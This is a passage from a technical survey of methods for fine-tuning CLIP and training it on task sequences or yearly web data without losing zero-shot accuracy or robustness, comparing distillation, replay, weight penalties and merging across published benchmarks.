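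The team first trains the autoencoder on the original CLIP's embeddings and freezes it. During fine-tuning, every image goes through both the current model and a frozen copy of the original. Let Δr be the difference between their embeddings, s⁰ and s the activations of the dictionary entries in the original and the current model, Δs the difference between those, D the matrix of dictionary directions and p the number of entries. The loss is

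$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\,\|\Delta r-D\,\Delta s\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k=0}|s_k|$$

The first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express, and the second discourages adding concepts that the original model did not detect in the image. Since 16 entries must be active, fine-tuning mostly reweights concepts the model had already detected. In one example, the original CLIP classified a pirate ship as a schooner. SAE-FT raised the weight of the "pirate ship" entry above that of the "schooner" entry and kept both.

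SAE-FT reached 82.9% on ImageNet, 78.5% on ImageNet-R and 52.6% on ImageNet-A. Relative to the fine-tuning baseline in the same table, it regained 113% of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-R and 147% of that lost on ImageNet-A. That baseline comes from another team's paper, and as with FLYP, a different baseline would change these percentages. The comparison with the original CLIP is more telling, and SAE-FT scored higher than it on all four shifted test sets. SAE-FT also worked on SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model that lost more accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning. Its ImageNet-R accuracy fell from 91.7% to 75.1% with ordinary fine-tuning but reached 90.2% with SAE-FT, which recovered 91% of the loss.

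The dictionary contributes little to these scores. When Morelli and colleagues replaced both penalties with the squared length of Δr, the model scored 82.8% on ImageNet and averaged 64.5% on the four shifted sets, against 82.9% and 64.6% for SAE-FT, and repeated runs differ by about as much. The simpler penalty is self-distillation on the embeddings, so most of the protection comes from staying close to a frozen copy of the original CLIP. The dictionary may help where the original CLIP is weak. Under shift on iWildCam, SAE-FT scored 38.1 and the simpler penalty 34.7, although SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 between runs.

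The dictionary does show how much fine-tuning changes the model's features. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the active entries were the same as before, compared with 43% for WiSE-FT, 67% for the simpler penalty and 78% for SAE-FT. Yet WiSE-FT has nearly the same accuracy as SAE-FT on the shifted test sets, so a model can replace many of these features and still be robust. SAE-FT is also sensitive to the number of active entries. Raising it from 16 to 32 without changing the penalties lowered ImageNet-R accuracy to 72.0%, close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

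### No protection against adversarial perturbations

Chopra and colleagues also attacked each model, changing each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255. Accuracy on the attacked ImageNet photographs was 0.00% for the original CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT and FLYP. The original CLIP had no robustness to this attack for fine-tuning to remove, so a method that keeps a model close to CLIP cannot provide it.

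GRACE fine-tunes CLIP through LoRA on both clean and attacked images. It also perturbs the weights in the most harmful direction it can find, so that the model has to work under small changes to either the image or the weights. A penalty keeps three embeddings of each image close together: one of the clean image, one of the attacked image and one computed with the perturbed weights. On ViT-B/16, GRACE classified 32.4% of the attacked photographs correctly and 82.3% of the clean ones.

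The gain came with weaker results on natural shifts. GRACE scored 67.8% on ImageNet-R, recovering 18% of the loss, and 31.2% on ImageNet-A, 5.4 points below ordinary fine-tuning. This trade-off is hard to see in Chopra and colleagues' headline figure for ViT-B/32, which puts GRACE's accuracy outside ImageNet at 57.0%, almost the same as the original CLIP's 57.4%. That average includes ImageNet-V2, where fine-tuning helps, and eight unrelated datasets. On ImageNet-R alone, accuracy fell from 68.8% with the original CLIP to 58.5% with GRACE.

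Fine-tuning can also affect robustness to attacks and robustness to distribution shift differently in other networks. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, repeatedly tested a vision model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled collection, during fine-tuning. On one dataset of everyday objects, accuracy under a weaker attack rose to about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy rose to around 90%. In a separate experiment on DomainNet, accuracy on unfamiliar styles closely followed ordinary accuracy.

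## Training CLIP on a sequence of tasks

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet is a single round of training, but a model in long use may have to learn several tasks in turn, such as classifying aircraft and then flowers. Each round starts from the weights changed by the previous one. *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2023) introduced the usual benchmark for this situation, Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning (MTIL), together with a method called ZSCL.

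MTIL trains CLIP on eleven datasets in a row, with 1,201 classes in total. In alphabetical order by name (Order I), the datasets cover aircraft models, mixed objects (Caltech101), small pictures of everyday things (CIFAR-100), textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT), flowers, food, handwritten digits (MNIST), pet breeds, cars and scenes (SUN397). The researchers also use a random order (Order II) to check whether the sequence matters. After training on each dataset, they test the model on all eleven. They specify which dataset each test image comes from, so the model only has to choose among that dataset's classes.

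### What the MTIL scores measure

The results form a grid with one row per training step and one column per dataset. Here is an invented grid for three datasets:

| After training on | Aircraft | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50 | 66 | 58 |
| Flowers | 44 | 95 | 54 |
| Cars | 40 | 91 | 85 |

Transfer uses only the cells above the diagonal, where the model has not yet trained on the dataset. Flowers scores 66 and cars averages 56, so Transfer is their mean, 61. If the original CLIP scored 71 on flowers and 65 on cars, a mean of 68, then training has lowered zero-shot accuracy by 7 points. Last is the mean of the bottom row, 72, and Avg. is the mean of the whole grid, 64.8.

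Transfer measures retention, because CLIP could already do these tasks to some extent before training began. Last mixes learning with forgetting, so a model that learns a task well and then forgets part of it can get the same score as one that never learned it well. Neither score measures how well the model handles changed inputs. The flower test photographs, for example, come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a model could lose all its accuracy on foggy images without any change in its MTIL scores.

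Training on the datasets one after another with no protection against forgetting lowers Transfer from 69.4% to 44.6% in Order I. Accuracy on Cars falls most, from 64.7% to 20.5%, before the model has trained on any Cars images. Last rises from 65.3% to 77.3% because the model learns the new tasks, but eleven copies of CLIP, each fine-tuned on one dataset, would average 89.2%.

Older methods help little with Transfer. iCaRL, which replays stored images from earlier tasks, raises Last to 80.1% but Transfer only to 50.4%, recovering 23% of the loss. The stored images are examples of the new tasks and don't cover what CLIP learned in pretraining. WiSE-FT, the averaging of old and new weights that worked well on ImageNet, recovers 31%. In a long sequence, either choice of old weights has a drawback. Averaging equally with the original CLIP after every task halves the weight change from the first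 task eleven times, leaving about 0.05% of it unless later training restores it. Zheng and colleagues got better results by averaging with the model from the previous task, but that model has already drifted from the original.

### ZSCL: distilling from the original CLIP

ZSCL keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP as a teacher. It uses a separate set of 100,000 random ImageNet photographs, without their labels, as reference images and captions from an unrelated collection as reference texts. The teacher and student each compare a reference image with a batch of texts and convert the similarities into probabilities. The loss L_image, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

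A matching loss, L_text, compares each text with a batch of images. Both join the ordinary classification loss on the new task:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,(L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{text}})$$

The texts don't have to describe the images. For example, the teacher might embed a photograph of a dog somewhat closer to a sentence about a farm than to one about a bank, and the student has to preserve that relation. This is self-distillation on images from outside the new task.

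ZSCL also averages weights during training. It samples the weights at regular intervals and keeps a running mean that includes the starting point. If a weight begins at 0.40 and the samples are 0.44, 0.48 and 0.52, the final model gets 0.46. Zheng and colleagues found this less sensitive to its settings than WiSE-FT. A third component, a squared penalty on weight changes, gets less attention in descriptions of the method but does a great deal of the work:

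| Training, Order I | Transfer | Share of Transfer loss recovered | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | – | 65.3 |
| Naive sequence | 44.6 | – | 77.3 |
| Distillation | 58.9 | 58% | 83.8 |
| Distillation, weight averaging | 62.2 | 71% | 84.5 |
| Distillation, squared penalty | 67.6 | 93% | 83.2 |
| All three (ZSCL) | 68.1 | 95% | 83.6 |

With the penalty in place, averaging adds only half a point to Transfer. Distillation most clearly improves Last, which it raises by 6.5 points on its own.

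Zheng and colleagues also varied the reference data and found that the choice of texts affected Transfer more than the choice of images. Distillation gave a Transfer of 51.8% when the texts were the current task's class names, and 58.7% when they were 1,000 random sentences built from CLIP's vocabulary, about as much as with real captions. Transfer was 56.3% with 1,000 ImageNet images and 56.8% with 100,000. The current task's own images gave 56.7%, but the model learned the tasks less well, and Last fell from 83.0% to 80.2%.

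### GIFT: synthetic reference images

Zheng and colleagues named the need for an outside dataset as the main limitation and suggested generating one. *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Before each task, its method, GIFT, generates 1,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a crane". The class names in the prompts come from ImageNet, which stands in for CLIP's pretraining data, and from the tasks already learned. GIFT discards the images after the task and makes new ones for the next.

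Each synthetic image has a matching text, so GIFT can use a distillation loss close to CLIP's pretraining loss. For a batch of B pairs, the teacher and student each compute a B × B grid of similarities between images and texts, and the loss pulls the student's grid towards the teacher's, row by row and column by column. A smaller term trains the student to match each image with its true prompt, which corrects some of the teacher's mistakes.

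GIFT also revises elastic weight consolidation. Instead of computing the stiffness F_j of each parameter's spring once, on old data, it recomputes it at every training step from the distillation loss on the synthetic images:

$$F_j=\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{distil}}}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2$$

Here L_distil includes the term for matching prompts. When stiffness was fixed at the start of each task instead, Transfer fell from 69.3% to 68.0%, and Last stayed about the same.

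| Method | Transfer, Order I | Share recovered | Transfer, Order II | Share recovered | Last, Orders I and II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | – | 65.4 | – | 65.3 / 65.3 |
| Naive sequence | 44.6 | – | 46.6 | – | 77.3 / 67.4 |
| ZSCL | 68.1 | 95% | 64.2 | 94% | 83.6 / 83.4 |
| GIFT | 69.3 | 100% | 65.9 | 103% | 86.0 / 85.3 |

GIFT recovers the full loss only on average, with some datasets ending below the original CLIP and others above it. *DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores separately. In Order I, GIFT's Transfer was 7.0 points below the original CLIP on cars and 5.5 below on satellite images, but 10.5 above it on handwritten digits. Without the digits, GIFT recovers 95% of the loss and ZSCL 94%, so the two differ little in zero-shot accuracy, and GIFT's more solid advantage is in Last.

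Synthetic images are no better than real ones of the same kind. Wu and colleagues tested this in a version of GIFT with a plain squared penalty. Transfer was 68.9% with the synthetic images and 69.0% when 1,000 real ImageNet photographs replaced them. When they generated images only of ImageNet classes, Transfer fell to 68.3%. The generator's advantage is that it can produce pictures of earlier tasks without storing any, which raised Last from 83.7% to 85.0%.

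This may also explain why the two teams disagree about which model makes the better teacher. Zheng and colleagues found that the original CLIP was better than the model from the previous task on every metric. Wu and colleagues found the original slightly better on Transfer (69.1% against 68.9%) but much worse on Last (80.1% against 85.0%). GIFT's reference images include aircraft and other things that the original CLIP recognises poorly, and copying its answers on those images would undo what the student had just learned.

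### Experts with a route back to the original CLIP

MoE-Adapters, also known as MoE4CL, protects CLIP by freezing its weights and adding small trainable networks called experts. A router selects which experts process an image, and a selection mechanism can also pass the image to the original CLIP. In Order I, MoE-Adapters has a Transfer of 68.9%, recovering 98% of the loss, and a Last of 85.0%.

The newer DIMoE-Adapters, from Qin and colleagues, changes the number of experts during training. It adds an expert when the gradients of a frequently used one become unusually erratic, and removes experts that contribute little. It stores each task as a few clusters of image features. To identify an image's task at test time, it measures how well the image fits each cluster, then activates the router of the best-fitting task. If no task fits well enough, the image goes to the frozen CLIP.

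DIMoE-Adapters has a Transfer of 69.3% and a Last of 89.0%, almost equal to the 89.2% of eleven separate models. Its Transfer mostly tests whether the system recognises unfamiliar images, unlike that of ZSCL or GIFT, which change CLIP's own weights. On CIFAR-100, food and cars, its score equals the original CLIP's to the last decimal, as would be expected if the system had passed those images to the original CLIP.

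Under distribution shift, the same mechanism could lower the method's accuracy. A blurred image of an aircraft may no longer fit the stored aircraft clusters and so be routed to the original CLIP, which classifies 24.3% of aircraft correctly, instead of to the experts, which classify 61.7% correctly. MTIL has no blurred aircraft images, so its scores don't measure how often this would happen.

### A test on corrupted images

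*Mind the Gap* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did test changed inputs. Its method, MG-CLIP, relies on the modality gap, the separation of images and texts into different regions of CLIP's embedding space. Because of this gap, even an image and its correct class name are not very similar. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the average cosine similarity was 0.32 for correct pairs and 0.17 for incorrect ones.

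Ordinary training widens the gap because the classification loss keeps pushing an image away from the wrong class names long after the right one matches best. After ten rounds of naive training, the similarity of incorrect pairs had fallen from 0.172 to 0.058, while that of correct pairs had hardly changed. Huang and colleagues treat this fall as a sign that the model is losing its pretrained knowledge, and stop training before the similarity falls far. They train on the first task with LoRA, measure the similarity of incorrect pairs after each epoch (one pass through the data), and find the last epoch at which it is still within 10% of its original value. They then train on each later task for the same number of epochs. This limits the fall only approximately, since the similarity at the end of the sequence was 12% below its original value.

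Stopping early limits what the model can learn, so MG-CLIP adds a classifier that uses only image embeddings. The classifier represents each class by a vector that starts as the average embedding of the class's training images. A short training phase then refines these vectors while the encoder stays frozen. The final prediction combines this classifier's output with CLIP's usual comparison of image and text. On ImageNet-100, early stopping raised final accuracy from 72.7% to 76.9%, and adding the classifier raised it to 78.4%.

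For the corruption test, the team trained CLIP on CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten classes, then tested it on ImageNet photographs with four of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions at severity 3. MagMax, one of the comparison methods, fine-tunes all of CLIP on each task in turn and merges the resulting weights. The table combines the corruption scores with the clean ImageNet scores that Huang and colleagues report after the same training.

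| Model | Clean | Defocus blur | Contrast | Frost | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.44 | 41.95 | 55.07 | 38.23 | 43.20 |
| MagMax | 66.44 | 43.51 | 52.10 | 36.75 | 41.43 |
| MoE4CL | 66.02 | 44.24 | 54.82 | 34.75 | 36.09 |
| MG-CLIP | 67.29 | 44.65 | 56.02 | 37.71 | 42.47 |

After training, MoE4CL scored 1.6 points higher than the original CLIP on clean photographs but 7.1 points lower under Gaussian noise, so retention and robustness need separate tests. The selection mechanism cannot have sent every ImageNet image to the original CLIP, because the two models' scores would then have been identical.

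MG-CLIP is much more accurate under Gaussian noise, at 42.47%, and its average over the four corruptions is slightly above the original's (45.2% against 44.6%). It still became less robust in the sense that each corruption now lowers its accuracy by more. For noise, the drop grew from 21.2 to 24.8 points, because clean accuracy rose by 2.9 points while accuracy under noise fell by 0.7. The drop grew only slightly for blur. All three methods improved on blurred images, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of CIFAR-100's images.

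The table has no row for naive training, so one cannot compute what share of the loss was recovered. The test is also small, with one training sequence and one level of severity.

### STABLE: limiting how far the weights move

*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, November 2026) changes the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, but not the model or the loss. The method starts from a bound on how much an update can reduce the correct class's lead. If moving the weights a distance r changes every class score by at most Cr, the correct class can lose Cr and its closest rival can gain Cr, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Cr. With C = 0.2 and r = 0.2, a lead of 0.10 survives because it can shrink by at most 0.08.

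This reasoning applies to both noisy and clean images if C is about the same for both. But noise tends to reduce the lead before any drift occurs, so a drift that leaves clean predictions unchanged could still change noisy ones. The MoE4CL results would fit this pattern, although nobody has measured the leads there.

STABLE sets a budget τ for the distance between the current weights θ and the weights θ* from the end of the previous task. At each step, it adds a pull towards θ* to the gradient:

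$$\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+2\lambda\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The strength λ rises when the weights exceed the budget and decays when they are well within it. The pull is strongest just after a new task begins, when the model tends to drift most. STABLE estimates τ from the sizes of the updates during the first task, so it gives CLIP no protection during that task.

Li and colleagues applied STABLE to LoRA on ten-task sequences made from ImageNet-R (20 classes per task) and from the 100 most frequent classes of ImageNet-A (10 per task). The reference is joint training on the data for all ten tasks at once.

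| Final accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive LoRA | 64.3 | 28.2 |
| STABLE | 81.3 | 70.2 |
| Joint training | 86.1 | 74.3 |
| Share of loss recovered | 78% | 91% |

The joint scores come from a different kind of classifier than the scores in the other two rows. With the same classifier as those rows, joint training reaches 83.7% and 73.0%, and the shares rise to 87% and 94%. MG-CLIP is close behind on the harder set with that classifier, at 69.6%. With only 1,164 test images, the difference of half a point is not meaningful.

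The model trains on paintings, toys and tattoos and is then tested on more of them, so the scores measure how well it learns and remembers the classes rather than its robustness, despite the names of the datasets.

For zero-shot accuracy, Li and colleagues tested the trained models on food, pets, flowers, textures and cars. The averages over the five datasets are:

| After training on | Original CLIP | Naive LoRA | STABLE | Share of loss recovered |
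|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 70.2 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 107% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 45.3 | 70.8 | 102% |
| ImageNet-A-100 | 70.2 | 28.9 | 69.7 | 99% |

Joint training with an ordinary optimiser also kept accuracy between 69.8% and 70.9% on these five datasets. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from training on the classes a few at a time, since training on the same images all at once did little harm. If the old data are still available, mixing them in may protect zero-shot accuracy about as well as a special method.

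### Whether distillation is needed

ZSCL and GIFT depend on distillation, while MG-CLIP, STABLE and NuSA-CL do not use it. NuSA-CL, from *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (Jo and Kim, 2025), also stores no old data and keeps no second model.

NuSA-CL looks for room inside CLIP's existing weights. A weight matrix W can be split by singular value decomposition into a sum of separate directions, each with a number for its strength. A limited set of strong directions accounts for most of the matrix, and Jo and Kim assume that these hold most of what the model knows. They confine the new learning to the weak ones:

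$$\Delta W=U_n\,M\,V_n^\top$$

U_n and V_n contain up to 128 weak directions and stay frozen, so training adjusts only the small square matrix M. After each task, the method adds ΔW to W and repeats the decomposition for the next task. When Jo and Kim compared starting points for the updates, weak directions led to 2.6 points of forgetting, against 4.4 for strong directions and 4.6 for random ones. They acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee covers only the overlap between old and new weights. An image whose features lie along the weak directions could still get a different answer.

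In Order I, NuSA-CL has a Transfer of 68.6%, recovering 97% of the loss, and a Last of 82.8%, compared with 68.1% and 83.6% for ZSCL. Jo and Kim report 1.2 GPU-hours for NuSA-CL, their method, and 47 for ZSCL, which also needs 10.5 GB of extra storage. NuSA-CL also has the advantage in long sequences. When they split CIFAR-100 into 50 steps, it finished at 71.9% and ZSCL at 67.4%, barely above the 65.9% of CLIP without training on those steps.

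LoRA is part of the explanation. In Jo and Kim's comparison, LoRA alone has a Transfer of 63.9%, recovering 78% of what full fine-tuning loses. ZSCL and GIFT update all of CLIP's weights, so they have much more damage to prevent. However, LoRA does not always prevent the damage, as the collapse of naive LoRA on ImageNet-A-100 shows.

Direct comparisons within one system give mixed results. Huang and colleagues tried a standard distillation loss on ImageNet-100 and got 75.9%, a point less than early stopping alone. The loss kept the similarities almost exactly at their original values, and the model learned little. Li and colleagues added distillation to STABLE on a vision model other than CLIP. This left accuracy unchanged over 10 tasks and lowered it from 73.1% to 66.2% over 100. However, they distilled from the previous model on the new task's images, and ZSCL's results suggest that both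 the teacher and the data were poor choices. In GIFT, adding distillation to a squared penalty raised Transfer from 61.0% to 68.3% and Last from 75.9% to 84.7%.

He, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* that distillation works better when it concentrates on the images most at risk, those near the boundary between an old class and a new one. If P is the probability of the old class in a choice between the two, a small change in the scores changes P in proportion to P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99, so the same small change in scores moves P about 25 times as much for an image on the boundary as for one with P at 0.99.

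Their method, SeGP-CL, has no old images, so it makes substitutes near the boundary. It picks new-task images that already resemble an old class and, as in an adversarial attack, alters each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255 until the previous model matches them to the old class. It then distils the previous model's outputs on these images. After ten tasks on CIFAR-100, SeGP-CL reached 84.6%, compared with 80.6% for MG-CLIP. He and colleagues also add a penalty on changes among the text embeddings and a classifier based on average image features, so the difference cannot be attributed to distillation alone.

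CLIP can thus keep its zero-shot accuracy without distillation, at least when LoRA or a similar restriction limits the training. There is better support for using distillation to help CLIP remember the new tasks, as GIFT and SeGP-CL both do effectively.

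## Updating CLIP as web data changes over the years

Web data also arrives in sequence, but nobody chooses the order. New products, events and styles of photograph keep appearing, and they are missing from the training data of a CLIP model trained a few years earlier. *TIC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar et al., 2023) introduced the first web-scale tests of this shift over time and used them to compare ways of updating a CLIP model once a year.

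### Dating 12.7 billion image-text pairs

Their largest dataset, TiC-DataComp, adds dates to CommonPool, a public collection of image-text pairs from Common Crawl. Common Crawl archives a snapshot of the web about once a month. Garg and colleagues repeated the crawl processing and dated each pair by the earliest snapshot containing it, which produced 12.7 billion dated pairs from 2014 to 2022. A picture may be online for years before the crawler reaches it, so its crawl date can be later than its upload date. To check the crawl dates, the team looked up when 10,000 of the Flickr images were uploaded and found that later crawl dates generally went with later upload dates.

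The experiments group the months into years and treat 2014 to 2016 as one, which gives seven steps. Each step has its own test sets, and the team removed their image-caption pairs from the training data. In the main test, the model matches 4,000 images from one year with their captions, and the score is the percentage of cases where the correct match ranks first. A second test uses ImageNet's classes, with pictures whose caption contains exactly one class name and resembles that class's definition. The team did not use CLIP to select these pictures, because that could favour ones CLIP already handles well.

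OpenAI trained CLIP on data up to 2020. When it matches images with text from 2021 and 2022, its accuracy is about 8% lower than that of newer models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The newer models do about as well on recent image-text pairs as on old ones. They might have seen the test pairs during training, since both the test and training data come from Common Crawl, but Garg and colleagues trained replacement models without those pairs and found the same pattern.

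The loss varies by subject, and is larger for captions that mention COVID-19 and small for pictures from Flickr. The average drop on ImageNet's classes is only about 1%, while for motor vehicles the paper gives 4% in one place and 7% in another. Some classes have changed meaning, as pictures of masks shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones. ImageNet's usual shifted test sets don't capture any of these differences, and OpenAI's models look slightly more robust than the newer ones on those tests.

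Much of this shift thus consists of new things and new names, so the practical problem is to train the model on new data, using little compute, without losing what it learned from old data.

### Ways to spend a yearly budget

Most of the strategies have the same compute budget, C, every year. The simplest one loads last year's weights (a warm start) and trains only on the new year's data. Patching does the same, then averages the new weights with last year's patched weights, using the mix that performs best on past years. Learning without forgetting (LwF), a form of distillation, also trains only on the new data, but adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the image-text similarities of last year's checkpoint and those of the current model. It uses about 20% more compute because every batch has to go through both models.

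Replay combines a warm start with old data. In the fullest version, the model trains on the new year's pairs mixed with all earlier ones. The compute stays at C, so the model trains on each pair less often as the pool grows. Two other versions limit the old data to the size of one year's new data. One takes equal amounts from every past year, and the other halves the amount from each past year whenever a new year arrives.

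The alternative to a warm start is to train a new model from random weights on all the data so far. Garg and colleagues call this Restart when the compute budget is C each year. Their oracle is trained the same way, but its budget is C in the first year, 2C in the second and so on. This adds up to 28C over seven years, four times the 7C total for strategies that use C each year.

The table gives results for a ViT-B/16 model on the billion-pair version of TiC-DataComp. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ multiply-add operations. The two ImageNet columns show the accuracy of the final model, and the last three columns show matching accuracy averaged over the models from all seven steps.

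| Strategy | Compute | ImageNet | Shifted ImageNet sets | Past years | Current year | Future years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 2.7 | 44.7 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Patching | 2.7 | 45.8 | 38.9 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 40.9 |
| Replay, halved yearly | 2.7 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 58.4 | 41.4 |
| Replay, equal amounts | 2.7 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| Replay of everything | 2.7 | 48.9 | 41.3 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
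| Replay of everything, extra compute | 4.1 | 53.0 | 44.3 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Oracle | 11 | 53.6 | 44.0 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Compared with the naive baseline of training only on new data, replaying all earlier data closes 81% of the gap to the oracle on past years, 59% on the shifted ImageNet sets and 47% on ImageNet. With 50% more compute, it closes 89% of the gap on past years, 105% on the shifted sets and 93% on ImageNet, while still using 2.7 times less compute than the oracle. Garg and colleagues write that replay comes within 1% of the oracle on the yearly tests, but at this dataset size it is 2.2 points behind on past years and 1.3 points behind on the current year. On the largest version of the dataset, replay with the basic compute budget closes 75% of the gap on ImageNet and 65% on the shifted sets.

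Accuracy rose on ordinary ImageNet as well as on the shifted ImageNet sets, so the better scores on the shifted sets are not evidence of greater robustness. The gap between the two accuracies is 7.3 points after training on new data only, 7.6 after replay and 9.6 for the oracle.

The fourfold saving in compute also applies only if a new model is needed every year. Training the oracle's last model alone takes 7C, the same as all seven years of replay together, and it is 4.7 points more accurate on ImageNet. Anyone who needs only a 2022 model and has no earlier checkpoint would therefore do better to train from scratch. Someone who already has last year's model can either update it using C or retrain using 7C.

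With the same budget C for this year, updating the existing model works much better than training a new one from scratch. Garg and colleagues compared the two approaches on two smaller dated collections, TiC-YFCC from Flickr and TiC-RedCaps from Reddit. Restart, which trains from scratch, reached 5.2% and 11.7% accuracy on ImageNet, while a warm start with full replay reached 29.3% and 32.2%. Earlier work had found that a warm start can leave a network less able to learn from later data. To check for this effect, the team trained a classifier on ImageNet in eight stages, replaying the earlier images each time. Its final accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 80.9% for training on everything at once.

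### Whether distillation adds anything to replay

Garg and colleagues tested distillation only on the smaller collections. These are the matching scores on past years:

| Dataset | New data only | Distillation | Replay of everything | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | 42.2 | 36.6 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| TiC-RedCaps | 33.0 | 35.4 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| TiC-DataComp, medium | 25.7 | 25.6 | 33.8 | 34.9 |

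Distillation closes 15% of the gap on TiC-RedCaps and none of it on TiC-DataComp, and it widens the gap by 23% on TiC-YFCC. Replay closes 88% to 103% of the gap with less compute. The paper's text reports that distillation yields a 7% gain on past years on medium TiC-DataComp, but the published scores show no gain. Elastic weight consolidation does no better than distillation, and at all four strengths tested it leaves the model less accurate on ImageNet than training with no protection.

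These results are evidence against one weak form of distillation, in which last year's checkpoint is the teacher and the new year's image-text pairs are the only data. ZSCL did better by using the original CLIP as the teacher and distilling on outside images. Garg and colleagues also didn't combine distillation with replay, so we can't tell from their study whether the combination would improve on replay alone.

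The same kind of distillation did no better with language models. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly snapshots of web text from 2013 to 2024. In the longest runs, distillation left the scores for past, current and future months unchanged to three decimal places. The paper didn't combine distillation with replay either.

### Frequent small updates, data mixing and merging

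Most users of CLIP can't retrain it every year on a billion pairs, and may only want to add a few subjects. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (Roth, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) studies such smaller updates. Its benchmark, FoMo-in-Flux, trains CLIP on 41 datasets, including medical images, drawings and traffic signs, and measures how much zero-shot accuracy it retains on 22 others. By default, the training data arrives in 20 updates with a fixed amount of compute. The data shifts mainly in subject and style. One version orders the data by time, but only by the year each dataset came out.

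Splitting the same total compute into more, smaller updates made CLIP learn less and forget more. The paper therefore recommends a few large updates.

The mix of data in each update strongly affects performance. The default was one third new data, one third data from earlier updates and one third general pretraining data. Leaving out data from earlier updates lowered performance by 14 points on the 41 training datasets and 2.5 on the other 22. Cutting the pretraining data to 5% raised performance by 2.2 points on the training datasets and lowered it by only 0.3 on the others. The best trade-off came from 10% new data, 90% data from earlier updates and no pretraining data.

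Surprisingly, CLIP could do without its pretraining data, but the benchmark may make this easier than it would be elsewhere. The 41 training datasets include paintings and sketches from DomainNet, and the other 22 include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so some of the measured retention could come from training on similar images.

*BioCLIP 2* (2025), a narrower update in which pretraining data did matter, continues CLIP's training on biological images labelled mostly with taxonomic names. Each batch combines 69,312 of these images with 8,192 ordinary image-text pairs from CLIP's pretraining data. Mixing in these pairs did not preserve CLIP's general knowledge on its own, but it helped to give them a separate projector, the layer that maps image features into the space shared with text. Replaying old data in the right proportion may therefore not be enough when the new captions look very different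 from the old ones.

Roth and colleagues also tested model merging, which extends WiSE-FT's averaging of weights to a long series of updates. In the running-average version, each update starts from the previous merged weights and moves them only 5 to 15% of the way towards the newly trained ones. Zero-shot accuracy rose during the first updates and ended slightly above the original CLIP's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by about 3 points. Merging learned somewhat less of the new material, but it still worked well when they divided the training into many more updates.

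Patching in TiC-CLIP is also a form of merging, yet it closed only 22% of the gap on past years, probably because it trained on new data alone, whereas Roth and colleagues replayed old data in every update. A follow-up, *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (Udandarao, Roth and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. Fine-tuning the original CLIP separately for each update and averaging the results scored 54.6% overall, against 59.1% for ordinary sequential training with replay. Adding replay raised the averaged model's score to 58.2%, and giving recent updates more weight raised it to 58.9%. The running average did best, and more elaborate merging formulas made little difference. The running average's advantage over sequential training grew with model size.

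The guide is less informative about penalties and distillation. Its budget covers both computation and memory, and allowed elastic weight consolidation only 14 training steps per update, compared with 1,420 for ordinary fine-tuning. That alone could explain why the method learned so little. The guide did not test distillation, citing earlier evidence that it does not help when storage for old data is unlimited.

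Garg et al. and Roth et al. seem to disagree about whether to lower the learning rate between updates. In TiC-CLIP, cutting the maximum rate by 60% after the first year lowered final ImageNet accuracy from 24.0% to 19.0%. In Roth et al.'s guide, lowering it from update to update preserved much more zero-shot accuracy, with little loss of new learning when the decrease was gradual. The results probably differ because Roth et al. started with a fully trained CLIP, while the TiC-CLIP models had trained for only one time step and still had much to learn.

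Changing the network is another way to preserve CLIP's existing abilities. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) tests a version of CLIP with added expert networks, trained further on images with long captions. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data lowered CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4 points, while the new design reduced the loss to under 1 point. However, the experiment involves only one round of training, and the data is not divided by date.

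### When an updated model gets worse on old data

In the billion-pair experiment, a model updated only on new data was almost as accurate as the oracle on the current year (58.4% against 58.6%) but 11.7 points less accurate on past years. A developer who tested each new version only on new data would miss the gap on past years.

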